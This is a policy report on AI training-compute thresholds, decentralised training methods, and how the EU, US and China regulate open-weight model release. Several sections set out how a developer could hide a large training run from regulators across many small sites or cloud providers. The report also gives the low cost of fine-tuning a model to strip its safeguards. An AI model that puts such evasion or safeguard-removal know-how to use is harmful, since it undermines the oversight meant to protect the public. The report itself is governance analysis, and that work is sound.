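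Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. In September 2026 the open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on 18 trillion tokens, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The formula gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 535 billion parameters would give 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly place the model above the EU's threshold.

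Regulators track training compute because more of it has generally produced more capable models, and because they can ask about it in advance. According to *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026), compute is also practical to regulate because it is detectable and measurable, suppliers can refuse to provide it, and few companies make the chips. A compute threshold can therefore identify models that deserve a closer look, though exceeding it doesn't establish that a model is dangerous.

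### How outsiders notice a large run

If a developer does not disclose how many parameters and training tokens a model has, an analyst can estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. An H100, a common Nvidia data-centre chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at top speed. Ten thousand of them working at 40% of that speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

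Purchases and buildings on this scale are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* is a public database built from satellite images and building permits, and the organisation also estimates who buys, owns and uses AI chips. The method works even for countries that publish little. For example, in November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI also estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so the records of these five companies would cover most of the places where a very large training run could happen.

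But a building's capacity doesn't show how its owner uses it. Most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Only the developer, and perhaps its cloud provider, can say how much compute went into one model.

Marin publishes its training logs during the run, but few developers are as open. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI has estimated compute from a model's benchmark scores. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a database, but an estimate based on test results can't provide a warning before the model is tested. Coverage is also thin far below the frontier. Epoch AI says that at 10²³ FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

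The largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and produced xAI's Grok 4, which dates from July 2025. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so developers have probably completed larger runs since Grok 4 without disclosing enough to estimate their compute.

### Training at many sites

In a data centre, many chips train on different pieces of text and combine their corrections to the model after every step, which requires very fast connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in the same way over home internet would take about 5,000 years, because the run needs about 235,000 exchanges and each would last about eight days.

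DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, lets each site work alone for much longer:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and receives its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a set number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved and sends that difference to the others.
4. The sites average the differences, update the shared weights accordingly and begin the next round.

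Suppose one weight starts at 1.0, and training at two sites changes it to 0.8 and 0.6. The changes are −0.2 and −0.4, which average −0.3, so in the simplest version both sites continue from 0.7. Exchanging these changes once every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic 500-fold, with only a small loss of performance.

Later methods also shrink each message. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that used one of these, SparseLoCo. Each site sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 values. It used 14 bits for each (2 for the value and 12 for its position) instead of the usual 32, so the message shrank by a factor of

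(4,096 / 64) × (32 / 14) ≈ 146.

Each site saves most of the changes it doesn't send and adds them to the next round's difference, so small changes can build up until they are large enough to send. Since the sites exchanged updates only every 30 steps, each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than it would have with a full exchange at every step. They trained for 20 minutes at a time and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

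With DiLoCo, each site normally has to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Pluralis Research, a company that develops decentralised training, splits up the model instead. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the company cut a model of 8.6 billion parameters into seven consecutive stages and each contributor's machine held one stage. Coordinating programs passed every piece of text through one machine per stage, then back again to compute the corrections. Compressing the signals between stages about 100-fold made it possible to do this over the internet. The run mostly used consumer graphics cards.

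Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because much of the work is generating answers, which a machine can do with slightly outdated weights. For INTELLECT-2, the company Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to help train an existing 32-billion-parameter model to reason.

### The largest runs so far

The compute figures in this table come from the formula above.

| Run | Organiser | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants |
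|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 14 sites at once, approved in advance |
| Consilience (2025) | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved in advance |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Covenant AI, on its Templar network | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | At least 70 in all, about 17 at a time; open to anyone |
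| Pluralis-8B (2026) | Pluralis Research | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines over 40 days; open to anyone |

Covenant-72B's training was "open to anyone" only in a limited sense, because Covenant AI expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips, and few hobbyists own even one.

Another company, 0G Labs, says it trained a larger, 107-billion-parameter model in 2025. CryptoDiffer's *0G Labs Begins Public Retrain of 107B Parameter AI Model* (2026) repeats the claim but doesn't give the number of training tokens, so readers can't tell from it whether the run used more compute than Covenant-72B.

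Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023 after training it on nearly twice as many tokens. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Covenant-72B scored 67.1% and Llama 2 70B scored 65.6%. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored only 24.2% on MMLU, below INTELLECT-1's 32.7% and close to the 25% expected from guessing. Lidin and colleagues work for a competitor and tested a version from Consilience's first run, so the comparison may be unfair to Nous Research. Even so, it shows that compute measures what goes into training a model, and some of that can be wasted.

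### How far from the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs about 1,000 times below the frontier in compute. They had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. At those rates the gap shrinks fourfold each year, and a 1,000-fold gap closes after

ln 1,000 / ln (20 / 5) ≈ 5 years.

Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half.

Covenant-72B was larger than any of the runs in that estimate, but Grok 4 still took about 1,000 times as much compute. The gap between decentralised training and the frontier is probably wider now. If frontier training kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest runs of December 2026 take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 10,000 times as much as Covenant-72B. Growth in decentralised training may have slowed. If it had continued at 20-fold a year from March 2026, the largest decentralised run would have reached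 about 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by December, but the Pluralis run that ended in the summer was smaller than Covenant-72B.

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that anyone will assemble enough chips for it this decade. It compares such a network to Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins and once reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. At that speed, 100 days of training would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold but only a twenty-fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4. A network with as much money invested in hardware as Bitcoin, roughly $30 billion, could reach about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin pays its participants, unlike Folding@home, so the size of these networks may depend mainly on whether someone finds a way to pay for them.

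Adding sites also brings diminishing returns. Going from one site to eight lowers performance as much as cutting compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a central run for the same result. Small and mismatched machines add problems too. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) tested its system on models of up to 1 billion parameters and concluded that models of 70 billion or more would require new strategies. Covenant-72B passed that size, but every site had eight powerful chips.

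### Who runs a network without an owner

Decentralised training raises concerns about control as well as size. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a "no off-switch problem", where a regulator has no single point to act on. None of the four runs in the table fits that description. Prime Intellect and Nous Research chose their participants, and the two open runs depended on their organisers in other ways.

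A regulator could have approached Covenant AI or the internet services company Cloudflare about the Covenant-72B run. A program called a validator scored the updates participants submitted and selected up to 20 each round. Participants exchanged the updates through Cloudflare's storage. When progress stalled late in the run, the organisers lowered the setting that determined how strongly each round's updates changed the model.

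The validator ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. Covenant AI left Bittensor in April 2026 in a dispute over who controlled the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping control, as The Block reported in *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant AI's part of the network. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend them, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026). If Dare is right, Steeves alone could have taken away the participants' reason to take part. Either way, Covenant AI had designed the training and was steering it.

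Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that their run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A single gatekeeper program admitted every machine. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times, but only Pluralis's machines averaged the updates, and the company stored the saved copies of each stage. Pluralis aims to build a protocol that needs no central coordinator, with a model whose full weights no participant ever holds. Nobody could download such a model, so it would not be open-weight, and testers could reach it only through the network.

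Stopping an operator also might not end the training permanently. Covenant AI published intermediate versions of its model under a permissive licence, and Pluralis has published its software, so another group with enough chips could continue either project without permission.

### Could a developer hide a run this way?

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), training thresholds work only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and if models below the threshold stay harmless. Distributed training threatens the first condition. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) modelled a wealthy developer who spreads a secret run over many sites, each too small to need registering even under the strictest proposed rules. He estimates that the hardware would cost about $31 million for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly three times the cost of a central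 cluster, and about $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP.

The developer would get less for the money than these totals suggest. Rahman calculates the size of a well-planned central run that would produce an equally good model:

C(quality) = C × η × χ

Here η is the efficiency left after losses from infrequent, compressed exchanges among many sites. The second factor, χ, reflects the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train too small a model on too much text. In the $3.8 billion scenario, η is 0.39 and χ is 0.21. The sites perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations and produce a model equivalent to one from a centralized run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

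That is roughly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, which came out in 2023, and about a twenty-fourth of its estimate for Grok 4. Rahman's own figures therefore don't fully support his conclusion that distributed runs could match current frontier models. He objects that the formula too heavily penalizes training on somewhat more text than the ideal, which developers do on purpose to make models cheaper to run. But this scenario uses 51 times the ideal amount, and he concedes that the largest runs assume more text than anyone has yet gathered from the open web. His efficiency factors also come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and 16 billion parameters, far smaller than the runs he describes.

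Rahman and Epoch AI agree that large distributed training runs are technically possible. Epoch AI asks whether networks of small companies and volunteers will raise the money, while Rahman assumes a developer who already has the money and wants to avoid the rules. His 10²⁵ FLOP scenario is the more worrying one because many companies and most governments could afford the $31 million cost.

A training network that recruits strangers has to advertise, so a monitor can easily notice it, though it may be hard to stop. The owner of a secret run cannot recruit openly and so has to buy the chips, rent the sites and trust the staff. A developer might instead split a run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small part, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares to breaking up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules.

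Some critics think tracking computing power will fail altogether. The same paper discusses Mueller's argument that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would require total control of the world's computers. This argument seems too strong for now, because the largest training runs still depend on a few enormous buildings, though according to the paper these runs could become much harder to detect within a decade.

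### What the count leaves out

The second condition, that models below the threshold stay harmless, is already in doubt for models trained in a single data centre. Rahman cites an estimate that training methods become about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP to train could be matched with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ a year later and 1.1 × 10²⁴ the year after. DeepSeek's R1 was close to the frontier when it was released, but V3, the model it was made from, took only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a third of the EU's threshold.

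Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute someone else used. Suppose that Heron's developer trains its 30-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens written by a much stronger model. By the formula, this additional training takes 6 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²² FLOP. Training the stronger model may have taken 10,000 times as much, but none of that counts toward Heron's total.

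Reasoning training is also hard to count, because the formula covers only the text that a model learns from, and in reinforcement learning a model also writes many answers that its developer scores and discards. In INTELLECT-2, the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. An outsider who knows only a model's size and its original training text will miss all of this compute. Z.ai attributed GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 to post-training, so a monitor watching for new base models would have missed that release too.

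The training count excludes computation during use. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so an agent that uses Heron to process 10 million tokens needs roughly 2 × 3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. This is negligible compared with any threshold, but Lyptus Research's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex showed that a larger token allowance can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can handle. Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

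A threshold is therefore much better at selecting a few very large runs for scrutiny than at showing that smaller ones are safe.

### Reports from the chips themselves

Several proposals would track the chips directly. The simplest is a registry in which owners report buying, selling or scrapping AI chips. Rahman considers it especially useful against distributed training runs, because they waste compute and so need more chips than a centralized run.

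A registry would be harder to deceive if chips could prove where they are. A server at a known location would send a chip a coded challenge that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2,

where t is the time between challenge and reply and c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. A slow reply proves little, because the network may have caused the delay, so the method needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. Other designs would make a chip stop working unless its owner keeps renewing a licence, or let it exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of chips.

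Today's chips lack these controls, and owners could add them only to chips that already have suitable firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. Millions of older chips would therefore stay outside the system for as long as they remain useful, and developers can combine them with newer ones through distributed training. An inspector who knew where a cluster was would still have to find out whether it was training a model or serving customers.

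A registry limited to data-centre chips would have missed most of the machines in the Pluralis-8B run. For now this hardly matters, because a network training at that pace would need about 42 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Registering gaming cards would intrude on millions of households to track very little training.

Rahman rates a registry with location checks as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states, but this is his judgement, and nobody has tried such a system at scale. He doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help much, because a site in a secret training run could use less bandwidth than an average American household. He also suggests considering a cluster's memory as well as its speed when deciding whether its owner must register it, and estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret run at 10²⁵ FLOP by about half.

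Rahman's other main recommendation is to pay whistleblowers, which requires no new hardware. A run spread over hundreds of sites needs many people to install and repair the machines, and any of them could report it. The US Senate has passed a bill that would reward people who report violations of chip export rules, and Rahman proposes a similar programme for unauthorised training. He expects it to work well against companies but poorly against foreign governments, because an American reward scheme cannot easily reach those governments' employees.

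## Rules that apply before or at release

A rule about who may have a model must take effect by the day its developer publishes the weights, because no later order can bring the copies back. As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States generally requires developers to get permission before publishing weights. The EU makes developers of the largest models assess and reduce the risks, and California makes them disclose how they do so. China, whose companies build most of the strongest open-weight models, has begun registering some transfers abroad. In October it also proposed export controls that could hold back certain models. Supporters and opponents of restricting open release disagree mainly about how much time a restriction would gain and how valuable that time would be.

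### The directive that switched off two models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic needed a licence before making them available to any foreign person anywhere, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen employees, Fortune (2026) reported. Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The department later allowed access for specific trusted partners. It ended the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending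 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

The United States had never before applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train it, according to an essay in Lawfare. The legal basis was uncertain because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server receives only its answers, not its weights, and that may not count as an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government also didn't publish its order at first.

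If the department had sent Heron's developer the same letter a month after the weights were published, the developer could have closed its own service and deleted its upload, and Hugging Face could have removed the other copies on its site. But the hobbyist's version would still have run on every computer that already had it, for Americans and foreigners alike. The letter might not even have applied to the files, because American export rules generally exclude technology that anyone can freely obtain. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) lists this gap in American law among the reasons Beijing supports open release.

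The directive lasted 18 days, after which Anthropic could switch its models back on. Officials can lift a mistaken block, but they cannot undo the mistaken release of an open-weight model, which is a strong reason to check a model before release. The shutdown also gave customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence and advertised access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana promised customers a model free of export-control risk. The Lawfare essay calls all three announcements responses to the directive, but Z.ai cannot have trained GLM-5.2 in a few days, so the directive can only have affected that model's timing and advertising.

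### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on "providers", meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the European market. European Commission guidelines classify a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or can generate images or video from text. The provider of a general-purpose model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

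The Act excuses open-source developers from most of the documentation, though they still need the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, a developer must let anyone use, change and pass on the model without commercial restrictions. PPC Land reports that a developer loses the exemption by charging for commercial use. A developer also loses it by collecting personal data in return for access, unless the collection is strictly for security and brings no commercial gain. A company that makes people identify themselves before downloading Heron would therefore have to show that it does so only for security.

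Models with "systemic risk" don't get the exemption, whatever their licence. The Act presumes this risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate smaller models by criteria such as parameter count and dataset size, according to the American law firm Paul, Weiss. Providers must assess and reduce the risks, including the risk of losing control of the model. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it, so the Commission can learn of a model before its release. DeepSeek's V3, at about a third of the threshold, would keep its exemption unless the Commission designated it.

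The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw or recall a model. A recall could work as quickly for a hosted model as Anthropic's shutdown did, but for an open-weight model it would only end the provider's distribution and warn businesses to stop using the files. It would not delete copies already downloaded. Fines also have less effect on small foreign developers with no customers or property in Europe.

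### The one-third rule

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model can also become a provider, but only in exceptional circumstances. The modification has to use more than one-third of the compute used to train the original model.

Suppose a company trains a large open-weight model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, on 50 trillion tokens. With six operations per parameter per token, the training takes

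6 × 10¹¹ × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has used three times the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. Anyone who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula that gives the model's training compute also gives the compute for modifications of different sizes.

| Modification of the large model | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the original |
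|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to restore dangerous knowledge | 305 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.0006% |
| Adapting the model to a profession | 10 billion | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.02% |
| Major further training by another company | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²³ | 2% |
| Smallest modification that reaches the limit | 16.7 trillion | 10²⁵ | 33% |

The first row is for fine-tuning on as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their longest attack on filtered models. That would cost about $250 in computing, assuming an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its top speed. Reaching the limit would cost about $14 million.

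The rule therefore exempts nearly everyone who fine-tunes a model. As the Commission intended, this protects a clinic that adapts a model to its own records. But it also exempts people who remove safeguards, since that is among the changes that require the least compute. Even a company that crosses the limit has duties only for its own modification, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the Commission counts each company's work separately, four companies could in turn each add a quarter of the original compute without any of them becoming a provider.

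The rule does not apply to a model's original provider. Orrick notes that whatever the provider builds on its own large training run remains part of the same model, however much compute it adds. GLM-5.3 would therefore apparently count as the same model as GLM-5.2, because Z.ai built both on one base model. Z.ai would remain responsible for both, but a regulator who asked for new tests only of "new" models would miss any improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

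The limit also depends on what the modifier can find out about the original training compute. If the modifier doesn't know it and cannot estimate it, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to the law firm Freshfields. Analysts can estimate the compute used for DeepSeek's V3, so a modifier may use up to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If DeepSeek had disclosed too little for an estimate, the modifier's limit would be 33 times lower.

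Freshfields adds that when several parties develop a model together, the coordinator is usually the provider. That would probably make Covenant AI the provider of Covenant-72B, but it does not settle who would be responsible for a model trained on a network with no coordinator.

### American law

In July 2024 the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government not to restrict open-weight models yet, because it judged the evidence of added risk too weak to justify limits. It recommended that the government monitor the models, collect better evidence, and be ready to act on it.

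The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 took the same approach, putting the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control but exempting published weights. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* argued that this left a loophole, because a foreign developer who had trained a model on American chips could escape the controls by publishing the weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply, and has since treated advanced open-weight models as a strategic asset.

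California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including their later fine-tuning. Few open-weight developers are known to have used that much compute. Covered developers must publish a report on each new model when they deploy it, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law covers open-weight releases because it defines deployment to include letting others modify or copy a model. But it requires only disclosure, so a developer that has published the required documents may release the weights. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

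The most forceful federal action of 2026, the June directive, concerned two closed models. The release of Kimi K3 in July started a new argument about open models. Fedasiuk (2026) wrote in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that the release squeezed a year of unresolved policy debate into one news cycle.

### China's proposed export controls

The Chinese government currently has more influence over the strongest open-weight models than the US government or the EU. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable ones are Chinese, including GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

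China's catalogue of export-controlled technologies has one part for those that companies may not export and another for those whose export is restricted, as CSET explains in its translation. The restricted part has included some AI technology since 2020, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*.

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export controls. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. It would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports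 of technology for finding security flaws, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) reports that the draft is aimed at the highest-ranked models.

The Commerce Department's June directive required a licence even for using a model through Anthropic's service. The Chinese draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, but covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreign customers access to a model whose weights it may not send abroad. This makes sense for a government that wants to keep control, because it can have a hosted service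 shut down later.

AsiaOne also reports that the draft leaves out technology that is already public. The controls would therefore not cover the published weights of GLM-5.3, which they could not restrict in practice anyway. Open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the ministry expects most AI technology to remain freely exportable. The effect on open-weight models depends largely on how officials interpret the restriction on finding security flaws. It will affect few of them if it covers only specialised hacking tools, but it could apply to every leading model if it covers any model that is good at finding flaws, since strong coding models tend to be.

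Public consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft was published. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that an account linked to the state broadcaster said AI companies could continue their commercial plans "as usual".

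### Are Chinese developers closing their models?

Chinese officials had discussed harsher measures before the draft. According to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), the Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July to talk about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, with options up to barring public release. Nine days after Reuters revealed the meeting, President Xi, speaking in Shanghai, urged his audience to encourage open source and called for monitoring and early-warning systems for AI.

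Analysts disagree about how far China will restrict open weights. In *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that China's most powerful models will not stay freely downloadable. Vivek Chilukuri's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published by CNAS, treats the October draft as a possible turn away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* called the draft "not the end of open weight". In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a Straits Times columnist wrote that Beijing was showing it could stop the outflow of open models but was not yet doing so.

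In August, Cheung and Wang had described a policy that would fit all these readings. They saw Beijing moving towards three tiers, under which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for frontier models, and would have to keep the most sensitive models inside China. An analysis in Tech Policy Press infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider any of those models an unacceptable risk. The draft would give officials a formal way to judge a later model unacceptable.

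The developers have become somewhat more cautious. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and Concordia AI reported in October that Moonshot AI had curbed the offensive cyber abilities of its Kimi models. But both companies still publish the weights of their leading models. The evidence so far shows delays and extra checks, which could be early steps towards withholding weights or a substitute for doing so.

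### Testing and staged release

A government could require developers to test a model before publishing it. The EU already requires evaluations of models with systemic risk. For an open-weight model, the most useful test is a worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

Someone also has to decide which test results are bad enough to stop a release. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* warns that officials will get some of these decisions wrong without reliable measures of dangerous abilities, and that a model cleared by mistake will spread worldwide. Test results also become outdated as agent software improves. Required testing is therefore better at catching obvious dangers than at proving a model will remain safe.

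In a staged release, a developer first offers a model through its own service and publishes the weights later. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking ability, Axios reported. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card, that ability "developed faster than we expected". During the first stage a developer can watch how people use the model and ban those who misuse it. It can do neither after publishing the weights, so the lasting benefit of a staged release is what the developer and others learn or repair before then.

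Z.ai's two-week delay was too short for CAISI to publish its assessment before the release. If Z.ai had waited for it, businesses and other governments could have read the results first. Z.ai also decided by itself when to go ahead. A required stage would be more effective if an outside body could extend it after a worrying test result.

Özcan and colleagues recommend tiers of access between fully closed and fully open. A developer might give the weights only to approved researchers, for example, but every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If each of 100 recipients has a 1% chance of leaking the file, and their chances are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

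1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, but someone posted the weights online about a week later. Limited access is therefore useful for gaining a few weeks for research, but it won't reliably keep a widely shared file secret for years.

### Licences, liability and safe harbours

Licence terms mostly influence users whom the developer could identify and sue. A hospital or a cloud company will usually obey a ban on certain uses, but a fraudster will ignore it, and the developer is unlikely to find out who he is. The EU's exemption also discourages commercial restrictions. Z.ai's MIT licence for GLM-5.2 permits nearly any use.

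Liability means that a developer has to pay for harm its model causes. It could encourage caution before release without a regulator having to specify every test. But a victim would have to prove which model the attacker used, and this is often impossible. The victim would also have to prove that the developer's carelessness contributed to the harm. If a criminal used the hobbyist's version of Heron, Heron's developer could argue that the hobbyist and the criminal had made the harmful choices. A small developer might also be unable to pay, and a foreign one might be hard to sue.

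Courts and legislators are only beginning to settle these questions. According to Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, China's Supreme People's Court has adopted a fault-based approach to generative AI software, so harm alone does not make a provider liable. Under the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developers and providers owe relative to its users. In the EU, a revised directive extends strict liability for defective products to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that publishes a model to attract customers to its paid service might not qualify for the exemption.

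A safe harbour protects developers from penalties or lawsuits if they take certain precautions. The EU has a mild version, a voluntary code of practice that providers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. Meta, then one of the best-known open-weight developers, refused to sign it in 2025. For open-weight models, a safe harbour would have to be based on precautions taken before release, such as filtering training data and testing a maliciously fine-tuned version. It could also protect researchers who attack models to test them. Lawmakers would need to update the list of precautions often, or the safe harbour would protect developers for taking steps that attackers already knew how to undo.

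### The case for restricting release

Supporters of restrictions argue that nobody can withdraw open-weight models, that people can cheaply remove their safeguards, and that the models are gaining abilities governments already consider dangerous in closed models. They add that the people harmed by an attack had no part in the decision to publish. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* says governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open models while leaving these risks largely unaddressed.

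Defenders of open release reply that restricting one developer may only change where people get the same capability. *Model Panic*, from the American free-market think tank R Street, accepts that open models carry risks, as closed ones do, but asks whether restricting a provider controls a capability or only determines who can reach it easily. R Street thinks the restricted release of Mythos Preview, for example, failed to contain the capability for long.

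The evidence partly supports both sides. If Fasano and colleagues are right about GLM-5.3, restricting access to Mythos Preview contained its abilities for less than five months. But selected organisations could repair their software in that time. The value of a delay of a few months depends largely on whether defenders use it.

The marginal-risk argument is also much stronger for some releases than for others. When five similar open models exist, blocking a sixth protects almost nobody. The argument does not apply to the first open model to reach a dangerous new level of capability, because until its release only closed models have that capability, and their operators can still intervene. A rule could therefore apply its strictest checks to models that would clearly be more capable than any already available to download. But a developer in another country may publish such a model first,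 and the rule would then have held back only the more careful company.

Anthropic, which sells closed models and has warned about open ones, writes that the danger from authoritarian states does not depend on whether they publish their models' weights. The most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for an army. Controls on chips or training could address that threat, but a ban on publishing weights would not.

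### Competition and sovereignty

An American ban on publishing weights would bind Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI but leave the Chinese models Kimi and GLM available for download. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that even penalties short of a ban would favour closed models at home and give other countries the lead in open ones. An industry letter published by Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compares open weights with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. The comparison is sound for economic benefits but weaker for safety, because programmers can read source code and fix a flaw directly, while nobody can yet find a dangerous ability by reading a model's weights and delete it.

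Hedlin argues that if people will use open models anyway, the United States should make developing safer ones a national priority. Attackers could still remove an American model's refusals, so the safety benefit would have to come from precautions that are harder to undo, such as filtered training data, and from better testing before release. OpenAI's tampering test of gpt-oss partly supports this. According to another commentary in Just Security, export controls can gain time but can no longer determine who leads, because developers on every continent now adapt and share models.

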